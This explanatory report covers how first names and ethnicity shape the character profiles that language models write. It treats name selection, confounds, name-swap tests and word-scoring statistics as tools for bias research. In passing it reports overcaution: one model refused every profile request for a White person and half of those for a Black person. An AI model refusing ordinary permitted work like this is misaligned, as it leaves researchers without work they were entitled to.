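# How names and ethnicity shape the characters that language models describe

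## What happens when a chatbot is given only a name

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write new text. When a user gives a chatbot only a first name and asks for a character, it will supply an age, a job, hobbies, a temperament and a religion. These details tend to follow the ethnicity and gender that the name suggests, and some follow stereotypes.

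*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) includes, as an example of the profiles collected, one that Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus wrote for Kazuyo, a Japanese woman's given name. Kazuyo is a 45-year-old middle-class librarian, petite, with black hair, brown eyes and light skin. She is calm, wise and observant, and her faults are perfectionism, indecision and shyness. Her hobbies are bonsai gardening, origami and tea ceremonies. She is asexual, and her religion is Shinto.

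The prompt asked for every one of these fields, including religion and hobbies, but didn't specify what to put in them. It presented the task as a dataset of characters for an educational game, gave the names, and asked the model to "treat all names the same and avoid using stereotypes". The name does give fair grounds for the hair and eye colour. It is less clear whether it justifies Shinto, which is at least a religion of Japan. The name gives hardly any grounds for the librarian's job, the shyness or the three hobbies, and the prompt would have allowed a different job, personality and hobbies.

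One profile proves little, because the researchers picked it to illustrate a point and the same request might produce a rather different Kazuyo on the next run. The model is also old. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list its retirement date as January 5, 2026, and the company has since released many newer models. But the profile is a good example of how much a name can shape the character a model describes.

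### How a language model writes

A language model takes the text so far and gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their example, cut down to four candidate words, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text and works out new probabilities for the word after that. The probability of a whole profile is therefore a long product:

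P(profile | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

The name is part of the prompt, so the probability of each token in the response depends on it. Replacing Kazuyo with Emily can change all of these probabilities, some slightly and others a lot.

The words a model has already written also affect what it writes next. The prompt for the Kazuyo profile listed hobbies before occupation and put religion last. By the time the model reached religion, it had probably already written about bonsai, origami and tea ceremonies. Together with the name, these would make Shinto more likely. An early choice that fits a type can lead the model to fill in later fields to match, which may be why such characters are so consistent.

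The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and predicts each next word. Its penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. Learning any regularity in the text helps lower it, whether that regularity reflects a fact or a prejudice. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he", and a model trained on enough sentences like it might learn to link professors only with male pronouns. Similarly, if English web pages mention women called Kazuyo mostly in connection with tea ceremonies, the model learns to give tea ceremonies a higher probability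 after that name.

A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They then train it on pairs of responses with one marked as better, usually by people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, when a user requests a profile, the Assistant invents another character and can still draw on everything the model learned in pretraining. In a shorter version of the work, also titled *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's researchers are confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains all of it.

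The later training can reduce stereotyping if the people who compare responses notice it and mark it down, but many of them would probably not see a shy librarian who grows bonsai as a bad answer.

The last ingredient is temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The model first gives each word a raw score u, and its probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the words, where τ is the temperature. With the scores in Jurafsky and Martin's example (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5), the probabilities come out like this:

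| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The odds of "all" against "the" are exp(0.3/τ), roughly 4 to 3 at a temperature of 1 and 20 to 1 at 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to "librarian" and "nurse". A model that only slightly favors "librarian" will, at a low temperature, make nearly every character named Kazuyo a librarian. The share of stereotyped profiles in a test therefore depends on the temperature as well as on what the model has learned, and a percentage reported without the temperature is hard to interpret. Siddique and colleagues used a temperature of 1 to get varied profiles. Testers can no longer always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic, since October 2026 a request that sets it can return an error on its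 model Claude Haiku 5.5.

In practice, chatbots do tend to repeat one answer. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the jobs that several models supplied when a name was the only hint of gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the people with male names engineers. Its answers for female names were more varied, with 24.4% teachers, 22.2% engineers and 21.4% executives. The study also found that two other models gave "rabbi" unusually often for White names, including Llama 3.1 70B, which did so 24% of the time. These figures don't match any labour market, so the models are doing something other than copying each job's share of the population.

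### Stereotypes, harm and defaults

A stereotype is a trait attributed to individuals because of their group, and it can be a compliment, as when a chatbot describes Kazuyo as "wise". Siddique and colleagues argue that even the belief that Asian Americans are good at math does harm, because it sets expectations for how people behave and overlooks those who don't fit, whose self-worth may suffer.

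Researchers count stereotyped characters as a representational harm, meaning harm done by the way a group is portrayed. A bank that refuses someone a loan does a different kind of harm, because it withholds something from a particular person. The usual answer to the objection that nobody loses anything when a chatbot makes up a librarian is that small effects add up across many users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, points out that with hundreds of millions of users, even biases too subtle for any single user to detect could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate. OpenAI was writing about users' names, but the argument also applies to characters. It assumes that people absorb stereotypes from what they read, which is a separate empirical question.

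Linguists call a group "marked" if writers tend to mention it and "unmarked" if they leave it to be assumed. If a story introduces "a Japanese librarian" and then "a librarian", many readers in Britain or the United States will take the second one to be white. Models have similar defaults. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models infer about people from their questions, describes the model Aya Vision as treating male as the default when there were no cues. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) collected 40 responses from ChatGPT for each gender it specified. The women were most often named Emma or Sarah (six times each) and the men Alex (six) or Mark (five), so the characters had Western names by default. The name Emily shapes a character's description just as Kazuyo does, but readers are less likely to notice it.

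The name Kazuyo suggests both a gender and an ethnicity, and the stereotype of the shy, petite Japanese woman belongs to the combination. It differs from the sum of a stereotype of women and a stereotype of Japanese people. Such stereotypes are called intersectional, a term that goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. She argued in 1989 that courts and politics overlooked Black women because people pictured the victims of race discrimination as Black men and the victims of sex discrimination as white women. A test that examines gender and ethnicity separately can similarly miss stereotypes about Japanese women.

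### Whose name is it?

Chatbots are given names in three situations that writers on the subject often treat as one. The name may belong to an invented character, such as Kazuyo. It may belong to the user. Some chatbots store their users' names, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* examines whether the answers change with the name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) simulates this situation with a line such as "My name is" followed by the name. Or the name may belong to a real person whom the model is judging, such as a job applicant. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests models as decision-makers, using lists of names that a typical recruiter in the US or UK would immediately associate with a particular group.

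OpenAI calls fairness towards the user "first-person" and fairness towards people being evaluated "third-person". It suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Invented characters fit neither category well because, although they are third persons, nobody is evaluating them and they cannot be wronged.

The difference matters because each situation has its own standard. If two applicants have identical résumés, a model should rate them the same, and any gap caused by the name is a fault. If two users ask the same question, the answers should be equally good. An invented character has no correct description to compare with. If a model made Kazuyo no more likely than Emily to come from Japan, it would be treating all names the same, but many readers would find the result odd. A good result in one situation is also weak evidence about another,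 since a model could rate résumés evenly and still put every character named Kazuyo in a tea house. This report is about invented characters and discusses the other two situations only where they help explain how models describe them.

People frequently ask for such characters, often many at once. Novelists and game designers want a cast, teachers want a name and a few biographical details for an exercise, and marketing departments want "personas", or descriptions of imaginary typical customers. In these uses, a person at least reads the result and can change it.

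Synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates for training or testing other software, is more troublesome because there may be no such reader. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that adapt to a user's profile, includes a prompt that has a model pick a name at random from a list and build a "realistic and lifelike" person around it. The prompt also supplies clues to the person's occupation and fixes the general type of their interests, so the model does not work from the name alone. But it requires the profile to agree with "everyday social common sense", and it is unclear how a model can distinguish common sense about people from stereotypes. If it cannot, the stereotypes end up in the test data as apparent facts about users.

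### Where the method comes from

The standard test of a name's effect is a name swap, in which researchers keep the prompt fixed, change only the name and compare the outputs. Social scientists developed this method to study employers. By 1970, researchers in the United Kingdom were sending out matched job applications to see how minority applicants fared.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African American name and the other a distinctively white one. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African American names 6.45%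 of the time, so white names received callbacks about 50% more often. The economists estimated that a white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the résumés could explain the gap.

The name also affected how much a stronger résumé helped. For white names, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to nearly 11%, but for African American names the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference too small to tell from chance.

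A language model is in some ways easier to test than an employer, because a tester can send it the same prompt with a thousand different names and doesn't have to wait for callbacks. But the results are harder to analyze. An employer either calls back or doesn't, while a model might describe a librarian with three hobbies and a religion, so someone has to decide what counts as a difference and which differences count as stereotypes.

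Studies that swap names in a prompt share a weakness that Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged in their own experiment, which varied names and not race itself. Some employers may not have noticed the name or connected it with any group, and people with a distinctive name may not be typical of the group it brings to mind. A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates with the education of mothers who had given their babies these names, and found little relation. Studies that swap names in a prompt need the same checks.

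## What names signal and how testers choose them

Parents tend to choose names that are familiar in their language, religion and community, so people with the same background often share names. A name is therefore a cue to a person's group, but only a statistical one. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of the people named Garcia in the 2020 census identified as Hispanic. What a name suggests also depends on where the reader lives. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, an overview of the problems with linking names to gender and race, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out that Italian parents tend to give the names Nicola and Andrea to boys, while German parents tend to give them to girls.

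### From counts to probabilities

To attach a probability of ethnicity to a name, researchers take a large file of people who have stated their own race or ethnicity, and count. The first quantity they can work out is the share of a name's bearers who belong to a group:

P(group | name) = people in the group with the name ÷ all people with the name

The same counts also give the share of a group that has the name:

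P(name | group) = people in the group with the name ÷ all people in the group

The share of people with a name who belong to a group, P(group | name), can be very different from the share of the group who have that name, P(name | group). Imagine a town with 5,000 white and 1,000 Black residents. Ten residents are named Tyquan, and nine of them are Black. Another 180 are named Michael, and 30 of them are Black. Tyquan is then a 90% Black name and Michael a 17% Black name, yet 3% of the Black residents are named Michael and only 0.9% are named Tyquan. Testers usually select names by P(group | name) because they want readers to connect the name with one group, so they would pick Tyquan.

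By Bayes' rule, P(group | name) = P(name | group) × P(group) ÷ P(name). P(group) is the group's share of the population, so how strongly a name signals a group depends on which population the researchers counted.

The largest published list uses voter files from six Southern US states that ask people their race when they register. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) gives the probability that a person belongs to each racial group for about 136,000 first names. Black people make up 21.8% of the voters in the files but about 12% of the US population, so for many names the listed probability of being Black will be somewhat higher than the national one. The files include few Hispanic and Asian people. The list leaves out names with fewer than 25 records, but it pools seven files per state, and a voter who stayed on the register throughout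 counts seven times. Twenty-five records can come from as few as four people. About 43% of the first names have between 25 and 49 records, so many of the probabilities may be based on only a few voters.

Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, used mortgage applications from 2007 and 2010 instead. They contained 2.66 million first-name entries, from which he kept 4,250 names. A name normally needed at least 30 applicants, but 15 were enough if all of them belonged to one group, so Takashi qualified with 17. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that these data over-represent white and Asian people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people compared with the country as a whole.

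*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of the race that people perceive in 1,000 first names. For 336 of those names, it also reports ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics. These ratings measure impressions, which may not match who has each name but are arguably a better basis for testing stereotypes.

The Social Security Administration publishes US baby names by year and sex but not by race, and testers mostly use these records to tell whether a name is male or female. New York City's baby-name list does give ethnic groups, but it has produced some odd results on religion. The Census Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names of babies born in 2020 and those of the whole population that year, so a cast of adults with currently fashionable baby names would be unusual.

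Testers of future models will have a better source. In April 2026 the Census Bureau published a table of first names by race from the 2020 census. It includes every first name shared by at least 100 people, which comes to about 53,600 names and covers 91% of the population. No such table was public before, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026).

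Testers can also let a model choose the names. Siddique and colleagues started with about 35,000 names already labeled by ethnicity and gender, and converted each into an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. They grouped similar embeddings into clusters and drew most of their names from clusters where more than half the names shared an ethnicity and gender. *ℓBISG* (2026), a method for predicting the ethnicity of real people, goes further and uses lists that language models generated. Testers who build a list this way can be fairly confident that models will recognize the names. But this approach is somewhat circular, since the names a model sorts most neatly into groups may also be the ones it stereotypes most.

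### Why distinctive names are not typical names

Tzioumis checked his list against 20,000 applicants from another year. Most white applicants had first names that were more than 85% white, and half of the Hispanic applicants had names that were at least 65% Hispanic. But most Black applicants had first names that were less than 20% Black, which means they shared their names mainly with people of other groups. A tester who accepts only names that are at least 80% Black excludes nearly all of these applicants.

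*Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) notes that poor African Americans tend to have distinctive first names, so choosing names with a strict cut-off for ethnicity probably also selects for poverty.

The same thing happens with white names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, took the 50 names most strongly linked to each combination of race and gender from three of these sources. Here are a few of them:

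| Source | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenman and colleagues | Jakyra, Shameka, Fatou | Avrohom, Bridger, Kolten |
| Elder and Hayes | Keisha, Jasmine, Mercedes | Todd, Greg, Walter |
| Tzioumis | Hattie, Mamie, Tameka | Alastair, Stavros, Shlomo |

None of the three lists of white men's names includes Michael, John, James, David or Robert, the five most common first names in the United States in 2020. The Tzioumis list has "Micahel", which looks like a typing error.

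The lists also have few names in common, and no name is on all three for any group. The Rosenman lists share no Black names with the other two sources and at most two names in any white group. The Elder and Hayes lists share 17 names with the Tzioumis lists for Black men and 17 for Black women, but none for white men or women. Two testers could therefore both report on "names of white men" after testing different names.

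### What else a name suggests

If two names signal different ethnicities and also differ in another way, such as the age they signal, the other difference is a confound, because a tester cannot tell which of the two changed the description.

Social class is the most studied confound. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports 151,899 judgments of 1,000 full names by 11,530 people in the United States. Respondents assumed that people with white and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. Some names, including Latonya, Tanisha and Roosevelt, differed from the rest of their group. One of the five surveys stated each person's degree. Respondents still placed Black names in a lower class than white names, though the gap was much smaller when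 the degree came from an Ivy League university. So if a chatbot makes Latonya a cashier and Katelyn a lawyer, the class their names suggest may explain part of the difference.

Some researchers dispute that class spoils these experiments. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends such names with results from an audit study, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's check on mothers' education supports the same conclusion. Crabtree and colleagues respond that data on real families are a poor guide here, because Americans often misjudge economic reality. Their point also applies to language models, which learn from what people write about a name rather than from the incomes of the people who have it.

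Names also suggest age, which is easier to overlook. Phyllis and Barbara sound older than Katelyn, and the Tzioumis list of Black women's names has Hattie and Mamie where the Rosenman list has Jakyra and Taniyah. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggest an age. Participants were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Their age guesses matched the true average birth years poorly, so a tester can't control for perceived age by looking up when a name was popular. A chatbot that gives Barbara gardening and Taniyah dancing as hobbies may be responding only to the ages their names suggest.

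Many profile tests ask for a religion, and some names strongly suggest one. The Rosenman list of white men's names includes the Jewish names Avrohom, Binyomin, Boruch and Yitzchok, and the Elder and Hayes list of Black men's names includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad. If a model describes Mohammad as a Muslim, that is a reasonable inference from the name, but a test using this list would count the result as a description of a Black man.

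Rarity is a confound because rare names appear less often in a model's training data, and the model may describe people with those names differently for that reason. Comparing Tkeyah with Emily changes both ethnicity and rarity, while Tkeyah and Jhett are at least both unusual. Name lists with cut-offs also leave out rare names, which affects some groups more than others. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida had surnames too rare for the Census Bureau's table, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. A tester who uses the table will miss many names from immigrant communities.

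A name can also suggest that a person was born abroad. The Rosenman lists of Black names include Fatou, Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa, together with Shameka and Jamarcus. The white lists include the Polish names Kacper and Patryk. A model that describes Fatou as an immigrant from Senegal isn't applying a stereotype of African Americans. Conversely, many Chinese people use a Western name at work or in conversation, so Jenny and Jingzhen, the names in the title of Siddique and colleagues' paper, could belong to the same woman.

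### A check of thirty names

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured several of these confounds in the names used in *AgentFairBench*, their test of whether models discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage. The list has 30 full names, such as Jamal Washington, Emily Walsh and Guadalupe Hernandez, with five for each combination of gender and group (white, Black or Hispanic). The researchers showed each name on its own to four models from three companies and asked for the person's race, gender and social status, and how familiar the name was. The models gave the intended race in 100% of ratings. Ten human volunteers did the same, and identified the intended gender 97.3% of the time.

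The volunteers rated Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings and never rated white names that way. Among the models, one rated 93% of the Black names as lower status and another, Qwen, rated none of them that way. The volunteers also found Black names less familiar, giving them an average of 3.01 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 for white and Hispanic names.

The volunteers judged the Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad in 95% of ratings, and the other names in none. Two of the models, Llama and Qwen, rated the Hispanic names this way 70% and 100% of the time, respectively. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for the Hispanic names as an effect of race. If a model treats Jose Rodriguez differently from Greg Walsh, the cause might be his ethnicity or the implication that he is an immigrant, and a test using these names cannot distinguish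 the two.

The volunteers also rated how easy each name was to pronounce. The researchers had expected white names to be the easiest, but Black names were (4.89 out of 5, against 4.60 for white names), and the hardest name was Geoffrey Schroeder. This suggests that testers' intuitions about names are worth checking. But the panel was small and unrepresentative, with ten people whom the researchers recruited themselves, and asking a model what a name suggests partly measures the associations that the test is supposed to detect.

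### When the cue changes the conclusion

Recognizing a name when asked is different from using it when the question is about something else. Tonneau and colleagues studied the second with 14.8 million prompts, in which a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answers did not depend on race or gender. The researchers signaled the user's group in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's stored memory, a stated label such as "Black male", earlier conversations, or a translation of the question into African American English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

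First names were a weak signal when the researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from these prompts, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Llama 3.1 identified users with Black names as Black in 4.7% to 11.2% of cases, depending on the list, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6% to 35.6%. When a label stated the user's race, both models identified Black users as Black more than 99% of the time. Several differences in method probably explain the contrast with the perfect score in *AgentFairBench*. Morla and colleagues used surnames as well as first names, chose well-known names from older experiments, and showed each name without surrounding text. A request for a character profile is closer to their set-up than to a question about weight loss, because it gives the model little information besides the name.

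To compare the cues, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each one shifted a model's answer to every prompt and then correlated the shifts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shifts from two cues rose and fell exactly together across prompts. Different name lists for the same group correlated at about 0.99, despite overlapping little, but so did Black names and white names. Most of the agreement may therefore come from the prompt including a name at all, so it is weak evidence that the lists convey ethnicity equally well. Names correlated with stated labels at about 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

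The choice of cue also affected which group the answers favored. The researchers compared answers for Black and white users across nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored white users, both by statistically significant margins. Across all combinations, 32.4% of single-cue results pointed the opposite way from the majority of cues. These reversals were rare with names but common with dialect, perhaps because rewriting a question in dialect changes its grammar and formality as well as the apparent speaker.

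These prompts concern users, and the answers were a number or a yes or no, so the figures don't transfer directly to invented characters, but the warning still applies. A tester who finds that a model describes Lakisha in a certain way has learned how it treats that name, and would need to test another cue before saying the same of "a Black woman".

### The same names in other languages and scripts

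All of these tests used English. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, a paper from a student research workshop, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) tested names with prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. They combined 100 first names with 50 last names for each of nine ethnic groups, for a total of 45,000 names. They asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both older models, to predict each person's score in a mathematics competition and rate the person's authenticity. The predicted score represented competence and the authenticity rating represented warmth, the two dimensions psychologists often use to classify stereotypes. The Chinese and Thai prompts came in two versions, one with the names in the Latin alphabet and one with the names in the prompt's own script.

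DeepSeek ranked the groups in mathematics almost identically in all five conditions. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, with white, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini's ranking depended on the script. In a Thai prompt, it put Chinese names first when they were in the Latin alphabet and sixth when they were in Thai letters. White names rose from third place to first when the script changed from Latin to Chinese or Thai.

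The authenticity rankings changed more. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last of the nine groups in English and first in Thai. DeepSeek, given a Thai prompt, ranked Thai names fifth in Latin letters and first in Thai letters. Some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated, so groups near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. A test that used only romanized names in English would not have shown these differences.

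Authenticity is an unusual measure of warmth, and a model might rate a Thai name in Thai script as "authentic" because it looks Thai. The researchers took many names from the rosters of international academic and music competitions, which is a concern in a study that asks for competition scores. They acknowledge that competitors often come from wealthier families and expect this to affect all groups about equally, but they didn't test that. Still, the names were the same in both scripts, so their source can't explain why the rankings changed with the script.

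### Should names stand in for identity at all?

Gautam and colleagues object to inferring identity from names at all, on grounds of both accuracy and ethics. They cite a study of nearly 20,000 social science authors, in which tools that infer gender or race from names had error rates ranging from 4.6% to 86%. The tools misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, compared with under 10% for white, Chinese and Korean people. The mistakes therefore fall mostly on groups that fairness research is supposed to help. The ethical objections are that such tools routinely misgender transgender people and have no category for non-binary people, and that American racial categories often make no sense elsewhere.

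Testers can reply that they aren't classifying anyone. Kazuyo is an invented character, so the test can't get a real person's identity wrong, and testers want to find out what a model associates with the name. Gautam and colleagues largely agree. They consider it acceptable to study the concepts that models connect with names, but unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people from names alone. They call tests with imaginary people "marginally acceptable", because treating a set of names as "women" or "Black people" reinforces the belief that names reveal who someone is.

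The reply is convincing if testers only draw conclusions about names, but weaker if they compare the characters with statistics about a real population. If a model gives low-paid jobs to 50 characters with distinctively Black names, the earnings of all Black Americans are a doubtful benchmark, since most Black Americans don't have such names.

### Choosing names well

A test needs several names for each group because any name has its own associations. Siddique and colleagues used ten per group. Morla and colleagues used five and recalculated their results with each name left out in turn, which shows whether a single name is responsible for the whole effect. Including common names also helps. Crabtree and colleagues set a minimum for distinctiveness and then took the most frequent names that passed it, which avoids odd names like Micahel.

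Before the test, human raters from the country whose stereotypes it covers should check the names. They should report the age, class, religion and birthplace each name suggests, as well as ethnicity and gender, so that the tester can identify confounds and replace the worst names.

Class is the most important thing to hold constant, but this is difficult with invented characters. In a hiring study, the tester can give every applicant the same education and job history, but a tester who wants to know which occupation a model will invent can't state one in the prompt. The tester can instead match the names, for example by using Elder and Hayes's ratings to find Black and white names that people place in the same class. If the test is only about personality or hobbies, the prompt can give every character the same job and degree, though Crabtree and colleagues' results suggest that this will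 reduce the class difference without removing it.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of cue and reporting results for each separately. For characters, a stated label is the obvious second cue, and it can bring out more stereotyping than a name does.

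## How the descriptions are scored

A name-swap test can produce thousands of descriptions, too many to compare by eye, so testers use several methods to turn them into scores. The scores measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. Every score also depends on how the tester collected the descriptions.

### Setting up the test

The type of prompt determines what can be scored. Some prompts ask for a description without specifying what to include. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used prompts of this kind, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The responses show which subjects a model mentions without being asked, for instance whether it mentions heritage only for some groups, but free text is hard to quantify.

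Fixed fields are easier to count than free text. The prompt in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* asks for a 200-word description followed by a list of attributes, and it supplies the permitted answers for religion, class, politics and sexual orientation. The model then has to give every character a religion, and the options may lead it to answers it would not otherwise have given. Testers also need rules for answers that don't fit the options. This study counted "upper-middle-class" as upper-class, which makes the characters look richer.

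Testers can also ask for stories, which show traits through what the characters do, or for a brainstormed list of people, in which the model invents the names as well. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) requested "20 diverse user profiles" at a time and examined which jobs and interests went with which names. The word "diverse" pushes the model towards variety. Earlier profiles in a list affect later ones, but most statistical tests assume that the profiles are independent, so they can make the results look more certain than they are.

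A percentage is more precise when it is based on more descriptions. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases* uses 50 descriptions for each ethnic group, so a result of 46% has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 60%. With 500 descriptions, the interval would run from about 42% to 50%. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the 50 descriptions came from only ten names, with five runs each, and each name has its own associations.

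Studies also use different sampling temperatures. Cheng et al. and Cao et al. used 1, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases* used 0.7, and some researchers use 0. Repeating a prompt at 0 adds little because the answers hardly vary.

Each request should start a fresh session with the chatbot's memory turned off, so that earlier profiles or stored facts about the tester don't become part of the prompt. Testers should also report refusals. When *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases* used stated labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request for a White person and half of those for a Black person, which left little to compare.

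### Words that set a group apart

Cheng and colleagues' method finds the words that a model uses more for one group than for another. Simple counting does this badly, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* using US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted each word's share of the Republicans' speeches from its share of the Democrats', "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one, because the most common words produce the largest differences by chance. Deleting common words beforehand is a poor solution because it would also delete "her", which almost certainly matters in a debate on abortion.

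Ratios, by contrast, can exaggerate differences in rare words. If a word appears three times for one group and never for the other, the ratio is infinite, although the three uses could easily be due to chance.

Monroe and colleagues' solution, which Cheng and colleagues adopted, starts from a word's odds, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. It then adds a prior, which works like a stretch of background text added to both groups' descriptions. Suppose the word appears y₁ times in n₁ words about one group, y₂ times in n₂ words about the other, and a times in the a₀ words of the prior. The difference in log-odds is

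δ = ln[(y₁ + a) ÷ (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) ÷ (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ ÷ √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

If a model uses a word 30 times in 10,000 words about one group and 5 times in 10,000 words about another, the log-odds without the prior are ln(30/9,970) = −5.81 and ln(5/9,995) = −7.60, a difference of 1.79. The standard error is √(1/30 + 1/5) = 0.48, so z is about 3.7. If the word appears 10 times in a prior of 10,000 words, the counts become 40 and 15 in 20,000, and z falls to 3.2. The prior matters more for rare words. If a word appears three times for one group and never for the other, the ratio is infinite without the prior, but a prior with one use in 10,000 words makes it finite and gives a z-score of 1.2.

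For each group, Cheng and colleagues list the words with a z-score above 1.96. A word that the model uses equally for both groups being compared will exceed this threshold by chance about 2.5% of the time. For an intersectional group such as Asian women, a word has to exceed the threshold in two comparisons, one with descriptions of white people and one with descriptions of men.

These lists can mislead in several ways. Testing 2,000 words at a 2.5% error rate could produce about 50 false findings, although the prior and the double comparison reduce the number. With more descriptions, smaller differences become statistically significant, so a longer list may only reflect a larger sample. The formula also treats every use of a word as separate evidence, so one description that repeats "delicate" ten times counts as much as ten descriptions that each use it once. Some listed words are left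 over from the prompt. The list for Asian characters includes "an", presumably because "Asian" often follows it.

The choice of prior also affects the results, so two testers with the same texts could get different lists. Cheng and colleagues took their prior from the other descriptions in their dataset. *tidylo*, Silge and Schnoebelen's software package for the same calculation, uses an "uninformative" prior that assumes nothing about which words are common.

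### What *Marked Personas* found

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between December 2022 and May 2023, so their results come from models that are long out of date. They collected 2,700 descriptions, 90 from each model for each of 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender.

The distinguishing words for white characters were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "blonde" and "fair". Asian women were described as "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". Words like "culture" and "heritage" distinguished several other ethnic groups from white characters. In stories, the same method identified "martial arts" as a distinguishing term for Asian characters.

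None of the listed words was negative. A program that rates a text's tone from −1 to 1 gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. Cheng and colleagues argue that this praise can still do harm. They cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, though that research concerns women who live with the ideal, not people who read about it in a chatbot's output. They also note that GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women. Praising women but not men for independence implies that it is unusual in women.

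Cheng and colleagues then compared the models' descriptions with ones people had written for an earlier study. In that study, Kambhatla and colleagues asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves, then to do so again imagining they were the other race. Cheng and colleagues counted how many words in each text appeared on published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models' descriptions contained more of these words than the human ones did, but only flattering or neutral ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". People used a wider range of words from the lists. The models therefore relied more on a few stereotypes, but this doesn't show that they were more hostile than people.

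The comparison also exposed a flaw in fixed word lists. GPT-3.5's white characters scored higher on Black stereotypes than its Black characters did, because it often described white men as tall and athletic too. The list also missed phrases such as "generations of strong Black women". This is the main argument for taking the words from the texts themselves, as *Marked Personas* does, although someone still has to decide which of those words are stereotypes.

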